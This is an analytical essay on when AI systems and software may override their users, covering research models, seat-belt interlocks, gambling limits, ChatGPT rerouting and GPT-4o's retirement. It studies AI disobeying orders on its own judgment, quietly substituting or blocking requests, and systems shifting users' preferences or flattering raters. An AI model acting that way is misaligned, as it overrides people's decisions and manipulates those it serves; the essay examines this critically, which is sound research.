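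Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra value it is expected to deliver over following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to do better. They prove that the best robot averages over the preference weights the person might have, given all the orders so far, and picks the best action for that average. If its model of the person is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless the person never makes mistakes.

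As orders accumulate, the robot learns the weights and eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person. Someone who gets a quarter of their orders wrong would eventually have a robot that disobeys a quarter of the time. More error-prone people have more to gain in the long run, but their orders are worse evidence of what they value, so the robot learns more slowly.

These results depend on a correct model of the person. For example, an assistant that orders meals might model only price and nutrition. Suppose its user starts a religious fast and cancels lunch. If no weighting of price and nutrition could make skipping lunch the best choice, the assistant will treat the cancellation as a mistake and order lunch anyway. In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot.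 A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

One of the two safeguards Milli and colleagues suggest is a simpler way of learning, in which the robot adopts the weights that make the person's orders so far most likely. This robot follows the first order it receives if any weights could make that order the best one. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it also acts the same way even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is.

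The other safeguard is a trial period. The robot obeys, for example, its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one after learning from that order alone. A robot with a complete list of features nearly always would have, so if this robot often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that in the meantime robots should "err on the side of obedience".

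This is a good argument for letting machines correct slips, but it does not extend to adaptive preferences. The person in the model already knows what they value and errs only in asking for it. If the woman who goes hungry for her family had such a robot, it would learn from hundreds of orders that she wants small meals. If she later ordered a full one, the robot might treat the order as a mistake and bring her less.

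The model also leaves out sovereignty, the value people may place on making the final decision themselves. An action's value depends only on the action and the circumstances, not on whether the person asked for it, so disobedience does no harm in itself. If people do care about making the final decision, the robot should obey more often than the theorems imply.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes that a machine's scope for disobeying instructions should match its degree of independence. It notes that grammar checkers already correct many errors without asking, although they have little autonomy. This is acceptable partly because of their skill and partly because a writer can see the correction and undo it at once, so both *L* and *C* in the override rule are close to zero.

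### Users who do things they would rather not do

The people in Milli's model err at random, so their mistakes tend to cancel out as the robot sees more orders, but the effects of temptation don't, because it pushes the same way every time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

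They model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the time an item takes.
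- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *m* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness" and write it as *p*.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it would like to leave, but it can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. The average length of a visit *T* and the user's average benefit *S* are therefore

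*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*).

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with everything else held fixed at *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Probability that an item hooks the user (*m*) | Average length of a visit, in items | Benefit to the user |
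|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only time spent would see that number rise steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this situation the content that keeps users longest gives them no benefit. The platform in their model fails even though it is trying to make its users happy, because it takes what they do as proof of what they want.

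More engagement can also be a good sign. If *q* rises to 0.9, so that the reflective self stays interested for longer, and *m* is zero, the average visit is 10 items long and worth 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *m* rises to five-sixths, the average visit is also 10 items long but worth only 5. The platform cannot tell these cases apart by visit length.

Content may also keep people longer just because it is slower, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while providing less value per item. Engagement can still be a reasonable guide, for example when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

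A platform can learn more by asking users whether they enjoyed long visits as much as short ones, or by checking whether fewer people visit as visits get longer. It can also insert a break. Users who are still interested will carry on afterwards, while those who were merely hooked get a chance to leave. If many users leave at the break, that suggests the content is moreish. A break helps reveal which users have a problem without overriding their choices.

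Later work suggests that the problem is common and that users cannot easily fix it themselves. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately record quick emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who tries to retrain an algorithm by refusing tempting content. In one example, a user wants calm music while working, but the platform earns more from whatever keeps them listening longest. Suppose lively music keeps them listening for 20 songs and calm music for 5. By the paper's formula, the algorithm would do better by offering calm music only if the user turned down lively music more than three-quarters of the time, which would take considerable self-control.

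Software could instead try to work out why people do what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers motives from records of computer use. It might infer that a student who gets a chatbot to do her homework also wants to learn the subject but has taken on too much. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored its inferences higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 vs. −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 vs. 1.72). In a separate test, the system observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, and the actions it proposed met their underlying needs significantly better and were just as useful in the short term. But the test was small, and a plausible explanation of someone's motives can still be wrong. Such an explanation might be enough for a system to suggest an hour of study, but the system would need much better evidence to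 refuse help with the homework.

Kleinberg's model assumes that the reflective self is right. This is reasonable for someone who overeats crisps, but the woman who goes hungry has a reflective commitment to eating less and an impulse to eat more, so software that always followed her reflective preference would help her starve. The model also leaves out habits, which Allcott and colleagues found to be important in social media use. It explains why a platform should not keep serving content that people consume on impulse, but it does not show that the platform may withhold that content from a user who asks for it.

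### Preferences that the system itself can change

Both models take the user's real values as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Like Ulysses, she asked in advance to be overruled, but no influence as obvious as the Sirens' song has distorted her later wish. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might also find it easier to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels fine about it.

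Carroll and colleagues model a person's tastes as a reward function, which gives the value the person would put on each thing the system might do. The system's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world, so the same action can have several values, one for each reward function the person might come to have. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best under all of these reward functions.

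In an invented example, reading is worth 5 a day to a user and scrolling through short videos is worth 3. A system can supply reading and leave the user's tastes alone, or it can supply videos and gradually shift those tastes until scrolling is worth 8 and reading is still worth 5. If the user asks for a book and the system supplies videos, under the override rule this counts as a loss of 2 a day by the user's initial values and a gain of 3 a day by the final ones. More information about the user would not settle which figure to use.

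One possible compromise is to add up how satisfied the user is at each moment, but the answer then depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the shift takes ten days, during which scrolling is still worth only 3 a day. Over 16 days, shifting the user's tastes scores 78 and leaving them alone scores 80. Over 17 days, the scores are 86 and 85. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore change the user's tastes, even though the user may never have agreed to it.

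Short-sighted systems avoid this but can fail in other ways. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which people click on at once and resent later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will keep offering it, while one that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait reduces people's trust in the platform. They cite this as one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

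They compare eight objectives that designers might choose. The table applies each one to the example, assuming that the user would keep reading if the system did not exist.

| What the system maximises | What it supplies in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the user's initial tastes | Reading | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Value by the user's final tastes | Scrolling | Rewards any influence that makes people easier to please |
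| Satisfaction at each moment, added up | Scrolling, if it plans at least 17 days ahead | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Value by the tastes the user would have had without the system | Reading | Gives up on helping people improve their tastes |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on tastes allowed | Reading | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Satisfaction at the next moment only | Reading | Can favour clickbait |
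| Value by one set of tastes that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Value, but only in ways that every version of the user prefers to having no system | Reading | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

A system that acts on a person's initial values can still influence those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial values will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

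The objective in the last row is the researchers' own proposal and the most cautious answer to the problem of distorted preferences. Suppose a user would value reading at only 2 after their tastes had shifted to scrolling. Shifting the user's tastes fails the test because the original user prefers reading. But if the system could find better books, worth 6 to the original user and 3 to the changed one, both selves would prefer that to having no system. The proposal therefore allows some improvements, and even some influence on people's tastes, without anyone having to decide which self is right. However, it would rule out most disputed overrides because the person's present self objects to them.

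### Why the numbers alone cannot settle it

Carroll and colleagues' most useful result for the debate about paternalism comes from two stories with the same numbers. In the first, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In the second, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. Both initially value being left alone at 10 and the AI's intervention at −100. Once Bob has seen the theories or Diana has exercised, they value further intervention at 100 and being left alone at −100.

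Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. A rule that adds up satisfaction over three or more steps turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and one that uses only initial values never gets Diana to exercise.

A critic could fairly object that the numbers are incomplete, since a good model would record that exercise improves Diana's health and that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs. But philosophers use these same facts about a preference's content and history to decide whether it is distorted, so someone has to settle that question before putting the answer into the model. Carroll and colleagues add that designers would find it very hard to do this for every situation that a general-purpose system might encounter.

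A critic could also say that Bob's first −100 is too small, because a man who dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist would give it a much larger negative value. But then the converted Bob could give the theories a larger positive value, and both could keep raising the size of their scores indefinitely. Adding the scores makes sense only if 100 means the same to both of them, and nobody knows how to check that.

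These problems already affect ordinary systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which finds the most rewarded actions by trial and error, come close to maximising users' satisfaction at each moment, as measured by clicks. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to maximising satisfaction as judged by people's final values, so they may learn to flatter raters into approving. Neither system needs an explicit aim of changing people, because training can reward influence that nobody intended.

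### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Carroll's model gives people no direct way to say how they would like to change. Diana might welcome encouragement from a trainer but object to one that lied about her health. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about what to prefer from preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone may want to enjoy classical music, for instance, but only by listening to it, not through subliminal messages. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may help to let a model score the change from one set of tastes to another, as well as the results. This would address the complaint that an intervention can create its own approval, but only if the intervention had not also produced the person's views about legitimate change.

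Recent papers develop this idea without settling which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral preferences shift over time and how this affects AI systems that learn from them. It argues that designers need to know what caused a change, because they should follow some changes, such as those that come from careful deliberation, and may want to ignore others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants repeat the original mistake when they treat the user's current preferences as fixed.

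Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and propose governing how people's preferences develop. They want this development to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They note that public health campaigns already treat some preferences, such as a smoker's, as legitimate targets for change. Their standards could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would leave him with worse information. But the standards would sometimes conflict. The woman who goes hungry has coherent preferences that she endorses on reflection, and better information about food might make her doubt them and so make them less coherent for a while.

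Somebody would still have to decide which standard comes first when standards conflict. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that helps people flourish, asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination should decide, and says such questions have no purely technical answer.

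## Software that overrides its users, and by what authority

Companies already sell products that act against their users' stated wishes, although philosophers have not agreed on when this is legitimate. Some only comment on a request before carrying it out, while others prevent the user from getting what they asked for. A company needs little authority to warn users but a great deal to leave them no alternative, so it makes sense to distinguish these methods before asking who may use them.

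### Five ways to act against a request

The table applies five methods to the grocery app's customer, who has ordered crisps.

| Method | What the app does | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Mentions the salt, then places the order | Eat crisps tonight |
| Delay | Holds the order for an hour in case the customer reconsiders | Eat crisps slightly later |
| Refuse | Declines to order crisps | Use another app or walk to the shop |
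| Substitute | Orders carrots instead | Return the carrots, after noticing them |
| Block other routes | Also stops the customer's bank card from paying for crisps elsewhere | Look for a way round the block |

Warnings and short delays are milder remedies because the customer keeps the choice. Blocking other ways to get the same thing is compulsion. Refusal and substitution fall in between. Substitution is usually worse than refusal because the customer may not notice it, whereas someone who knows that the app has refused can go elsewhere at once.

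A company that refuses a request leaves the customer as free to buy crisps as before the app existed only if the customer has somewhere else to go. In that case the company is like a friend who won't lend a van, and can argue that it has taken nothing away. The model in *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) makes this condition precise. It treats a person's freedom as the set of all the things they could do or be with the resources practically accessible to them, which can include an AI system. Call this set *Q*, and let *Q*′ be what remains when the software refuses. If the two sets are the same, the refusal only delays the person a little. If *Q* contains something that *Q*′ does not, the refusal has removed an option, and it affects the person much as a ban would.

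One of London and Heidari's examples is an older adult who uses a smart assistant for reading and grocery shopping. If the assistant is programmed not to order crisps, that hardly matters while a neighbour also shops for her. But if she is housebound and can't order food any other way, whoever programmed the rule has decided what she eats. A rule that starts as a nuisance can also become an effective ban years later, if the local shops close because most people order by app. Switching suppliers doesn't help when they all follow the same rule, as American drivers found in the 1970s.

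### The car that would not start

For the 1974 model year, US regulators in effect required most new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had buckled up. The device used simple electronics, and a heavy shopping bag on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting.

The seat-belt interlock fails Sunstein's first condition for the same reason a helmet law does: the protection was already available, since the cars had belts. Many drivers surely misjudged the risk of going without one, but the interlock also stopped drivers who understood the risk.

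The second condition comes closest to being met. Cars from the previous model year had a buzzer and a warning light. Leon Robertson, a road safety researcher, observed that 59 percent of drivers wore belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 28 percent in cars with the buzzer and light. Even so, about four in ten drivers with an interlock wore no belt, some because they had disconnected the device.

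Drivers complained so much about the seat belt interlock that Congress barred regulators from requiring it in October 1974, before drivers had time to come to appreciate it. Americans came to accept seat belts slowly. Only about one in seven wore them in the early 1980s. States began to require belts in 1984, and use now exceeds 90 percent. Under those laws, people who didn't buckle up could be fined, but they could still start the car.

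The backlash also led Congress to restrict a milder remedy. In the same law, it limited mandatory reminder buzzers to eight seconds after the driver turned the key, and it kept that limit until 2012. Officials who go straight to an unpopular override may therefore find it harder to use a reminder afterwards.

### Loss limits in Norwegian gambling

Norway banned privately run slot machines in 2007. The state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, replaced them with terminals that required a personal player card and stopped people from playing once they had lost a set amount. In 2016 it began requiring customers to set an overall monthly loss limit of up to 20,000 kroner.

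This scheme combines several of the five methods. The software enforces the customer's own earlier decision below the maximum, and refuses further bets at the maximum whatever the customer has decided. The state also tries to block payments to foreign gambling sites, where a customer who reached the limit could otherwise carry on betting.

The maximum applies to all customers, whether or not their preferences are distorted. In 2016, 20,000 kroner was nearly half the average monthly wage before tax, so most people who lose that much every month are probably in trouble. But the limit also stops rich customers who can afford to lose more, and it allows poor customers to lose ruinous amounts. It is therefore an unreliable way to determine whether a particular person's preferences are distorted, and is more defensible as a safety barrier that very few people have a good reason to cross.

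Milder measures also have some effect. Michael Auer and colleagues found that customers who received a message when they reached 80 percent of their limit later gambled less than similar customers who received none. This weakens the case for relying on the maximum alone, though such a message would mean less if customers could ignore the limit.

The evidence on wider effects is encouraging but hard to interpret. Ingeborg Lund, who surveyed slot machine players before and after the 2007 ban, found that they gambled less afterwards and had not obviously moved to other games. But her result concerns the removal of the old machines, not the limits on the new ones. According to national surveys, about 55,000 Norwegians had a gambling problem in 2019 and about 23,000 in 2022. The overall limit was already in force in both years, so its introduction cannot explain the fall.

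Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed more than 2,000 customers, and most approved of the limit. But most customers never come near 20,000 kroner, so they can approve of the limit without being restricted by it. The fourth condition depends on the people the software actually stopped, and a survey of all customers is weak evidence about a small group of heavy losers.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

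A more recent case involves replacing the model a user chose. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it answers, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month OpenAI began testing the system, and many people who preferred an older model, GPT-4o, objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

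Someone in a suicidal crisis may be like Mill's walker who is too agitated to think, so a soft paternalist can support intervening. The announcement's example was acute distress, but Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", a wider category that also includes a widow who wants to talk about her husband.

Suppose that 1,000 of every million conversations involve an acute crisis, and that the system detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would switch 950 people correctly and 9,990 by mistake. The policy is then worthwhile only if each person switched correctly gains more than about ten times what each person switched by mistake loses. That is plausible when the gain may be a life and the loss is one stiff reply, but less so if the system interrupts the widow every evening.

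The policy does worse on the second condition because a milder version was available. Users would think to ask about a switch only if they already suspected one. OpenAI could have shown a notice each time, with a button to switch back. In an emergency, it might reasonably have left out the button, but it should still have shown the notice.

The third condition hardly applies, because the policy does not need anyone's preferences to change. OpenAI's published results don't measure the fourth. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standard, but it doesn't show whether the people who received the new responses were later glad of them.

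OpenAI has since extended its safety measures beyond single conversations to take account of a person's earlier ones. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. When ChatGPT has them, it may calm a conversation down, refuse to give details or suggest something safer.

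In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 percent. This figure is hard to judge without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They are mostly accurate, but a mistaken one could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone in a later conversation without the person knowing why.

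### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. It brought the model back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing responses. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers can still use some versions, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

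OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4o because newer models now offered similar warmth, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. If these were its only reasons, and it did not claim to be acting for users' own good, the withdrawal was not paternalistic under Dworkin's definition, just as a shop is not paternalistic when it stops selling an unpopular product.

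The 0.1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the figure covers all users, it includes many who could not have chosen the model. Restricting an option reduces the demand that would justify keeping it, which is the circularity Sunstein found in the case of the contented workers. And if 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1 percent would still be 100,000 people.

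Sunstein's conditions give little support to defending the withdrawal as good for users who had grown too attached to a flattering companion. A person may value flattery because it is hard to get elsewhere, and that preference might well be distorted. But OpenAI reported that people also wanted GPT-4o for creative work, and nobody examined individual users to tell the two groups apart. Milder remedies were available, including a warning, a limit on long sessions, and more than two weeks' notice for people who had previously asked for time to adjust.

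Some users are not glad that GPT-4o was withdrawn. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report, describes supporters still campaigning to save the model eight months later. One wrote that their persistence was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. On 7 October, another proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, without its training data or methods. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. These supporters' views do not show what most former users think, because people who have happily moved on have little reason to campaign.

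The proposal draws attention to a problem with exit. Former users can easily find another chatbot, but only OpenAI can supply GPT-4o. The withdrawal therefore barely changes what is available to someone who wants a helpful assistant, but it leaves someone attached to this particular model with no way to use it. OpenAI does have a reason to keep the weights private, though, since it could not correct or recall a model that anyone could copy.

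In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (November 2026) reported similar complaints about a later model, whose fans considered its replacement inferior. This suggests that people become attached to familiar software generally, and that GPT-4o's tendency to please users may explain only part of the reaction.

### What developers allow their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for how models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. When it revised them on 29 October 2026, it argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The document now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Supporting human agency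 means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism from OpenAI's revised Model Spec. OpenAI doesn't want its models to follow instructions literally or aim only for immediate approval, but it also doesn't want them to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it and help them think again. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

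Under this rule, software may warn users and give them a pause for thought, but it may not override them on the grounds that they will approve later or would approve under different conditions. If the woman who goes hungry for her family asked for a meal plan, the model could ask whether she was getting enough to eat and explain what hunger does to the body. It could not quietly double her portions on the grounds that she would have wanted more after a fairer upbringing. In Enoch's terms, the rule protects her sovereignty even if her choice lacks nonalienation.

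Mowshowitz broadly approves of the Spec but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example is easy because most people who send one know the feeling of regret. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude. The company asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Claude may refuse a request without giving its reasons, but it should not deliberately weaken an answer and present it as its best effort.

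The constitution also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

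This test of hypothetical approval works best when the person has left some evidence of what they would endorse, as a student does when she says she wants to pass the exam unaided. A lonely man who says that talking to Claude is the best part of his day hasn't shown what he would endorse, and an observer could easily mistake their own view of friendship for his considered one. Anthropic's answer to his case, that Claude can keep talking to him and mention a local club, is sensible mainly because it is so mild.

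Both documents concern how a model behaves, but it was OpenAI, not its model, that decided to reroute conversations and retire GPT-4o. A user may therefore be talking to a model that carefully avoids overriding their judgement, after the company has replaced the model they chose. This isn't strictly inconsistent, because the routing system predicts danger, not what the user would decide. But rules for models offer users little protection against companies' decisions about the whole product.

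### Choice engines and assistants that overstep

Sunstein is fairly optimistic about software that helps people choose. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he describes AI systems that could recommend products and correct for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. A choice engine for car buyers might learn how far someone drives and show what each model would cost over ten years. Choice engines could save people money or protect their health, and by treating each buyer separately, they would avoid one weakness of a rule that applies to everyone.

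Sunstein still wants people to keep a high degree of freedom to choose, since they care about different things. He also warns that self-interested firms could use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct, and that AI systems may have biases of their own. A car buyer would find it hard to tell a recommendation that corrects for short-sightedness from one that earns the seller a larger commission, because both would come with a plausible reason.

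A choice engine, like a nudge, can only help people pursue goals they already have. It could at most tell the employees who never thought of running their firm that self-managed firms exist.

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied 305 people's reactions to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy. They may have objected for other reasons, such as a fear of mistakes, or disliked losing control without describing it that way.

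If people don't always recognise a loss of autonomy, a company cannot treat a lack of complaints as permission. But the finding doesn't show that users' own view is wrong. A person who lets software reorder washing powder has given up a decision they may be glad never to make again. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, similarly distinguish interferences by their importance. Interfering with someone's religion is a grave matter, while a red traffic light hardly violates people's autonomy at all, even though it stops them from doing what they want.

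### Who is entitled to decide

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that an AI system cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because it is not a moral agent. It can be built and used in ways that meet certain standards, but the duty to meet them belongs to its designers, its users and others responsible for it. So if a grocery app sends carrots instead of what the customer ordered, the customer's complaint is against the people who made it do that.

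Those people may be right about carrots without being entitled to send them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define legitimacy as what makes it morally permissible for some people to hold power over others who are free and equal. They complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise or public acceptance. A stranger who rearranges someone's finances brilliantly still acts without authorisation. Public acceptance is an especially unreliable sign of legitimacy because people become less willing to question an institution as they depend on it more.

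Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources of legitimacy. Consent often fails, since automated systems are opaque and people frequently can't avoid them. Justifications that all reasonable citizens could accept are useful but leave many questions open. Democratic authorisation looks more promising, though they are only cautiously optimistic about it. They do not insist on a single source for every system, and they accept that a company may use powers the law has already given it. But a new relationship of power needs a new justification, for example when a software firm begins to influence decisions that used to belong to a court.

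A chatbot company can reasonably claim that its users consent to much of what it does, because they choose to use its product. Their consent covers refusals they can see and get around. It is much weaker when the company gives them something other than what they asked for without telling them, and it cannot cover the company blocking a route that belongs to someone else.

Governments face stricter rules. Under German constitutional law, the state needs explicit authority in a statute for any interference with freedom or property (Engel 2026, *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Private bodies may sometimes exercise powers on the state's behalf, but only with a specific justification, such as their expertise. Political scientists also distinguish between legitimacy based on participation and legitimacy based on solving problems well. A company that intervenes for its users'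 good usually relies on the second kind.

An experiment by Engel and others suggests that these two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Participants earned money from a dull task and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They were willing to give up more of their earnings for a greater say over which organisations received the tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose according to their own tastes, and the researchers concluded that participants mainly wanted a say to get the result they preferred. If software users feel the same way, many would care less about having the last word once they trusted the outcome, though someone like Enoch, who wants the salt passed even if his daughter knows best, would care just as much.

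The table compares a legislature and a company with a third possible authority, the user's own earlier instruction.

| | Legislature | Company | User's earlier instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Elections, within constitutional limits | Terms that users accept but seldom read | The user's own decision |
| Stated reasons | Public debate and a published law | Company announcements, sometimes after the change | Whatever the user recorded at the time |
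| Appeal | Courts and the next election | Complaints and public protest | The user's present self, unless the instruction rules this out |
| Exit | Difficult, since the law applies to everyone | Easy if a rival offers the same thing | Depends on how firmly the user is bound |
| Conflict of interest | Tax revenue and votes | Sales, costs and legal risk | One self's interests against another's |

A legislature's clearest advantage over a company is that people have a right to appeal. Drivers who hated the interlock could turn to their representatives, who abolished it about a year after the cars went on sale. Users of GPT-4o also won their first protest, but they had no right to a hearing, and OpenAI itself judged the complaints about its decision. However, legislatures are slow, and people bound by a law can't switch to an alternative. If a company makes a bad rule, a rival can profit by offering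 something better.

The user's earlier instruction has the best claim to authority, unless something discredits it or the user has sensibly changed their mind. *Positive Alignment* relies on this idea when it distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, people authorise a system to align their actions with their deeper goals. Some may choose a system that helps them develop in the long run, and others may want one that simply follows instructions. The company's job is then to carry out the user's decision.

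The way a company asks for this kind of authority can weaken it. If an app turns on a "wellbeing mode" by default, users who leave it on haven't necessarily asked to be overruled. A real instruction would specify what the software may do, such as close a video app at midnight, and how the user can cancel the instruction.

### The case for company intervention, and the case against

A company is sometimes the only one able to intervene. If someone tells a chatbot at three in the morning that they plan to kill themselves, no legislature can respond in time, and the person may not have told anyone else. In Mill's example, an onlooker doesn't need to be elected to seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. A company that can recognise such a danger and ignores it has also made a choice, and few people would regard that choice as admirable respect for autonomy.

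Companies can also consult experts. In 2025 OpenAI said that it was working with more than 250 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that over 90 of them had contributed to its research on mental health. It added that its expert council would only advise and that OpenAI remained accountable for its choices. Consulting experts is a good reason to expect better responses. But it does not entitle the company to make decisions for people who are in no danger, because expertise, as Stone and Mittelstadt point out, is different from legitimacy.

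OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* offers one of the better arguments against going further. It explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage concerns society's good, but the same worry applies to the good of each user. A doctor with odd views about a good life affects some hundreds of patients, whereas a company that builds the same views into a popular product affects all its users at once.

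Different companies' models may also apply different values without their users knowing. Engel and others gave four leading models three versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means causing one death. All four were willing to pull a lever that would divert a trolley from five people to one. But when saving more people meant pushing someone off a bridge or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise survive, only Claude was very hesitant. These cases are artificial, but they suggest that how software treats a person's risky request could depend on which company's app they use.

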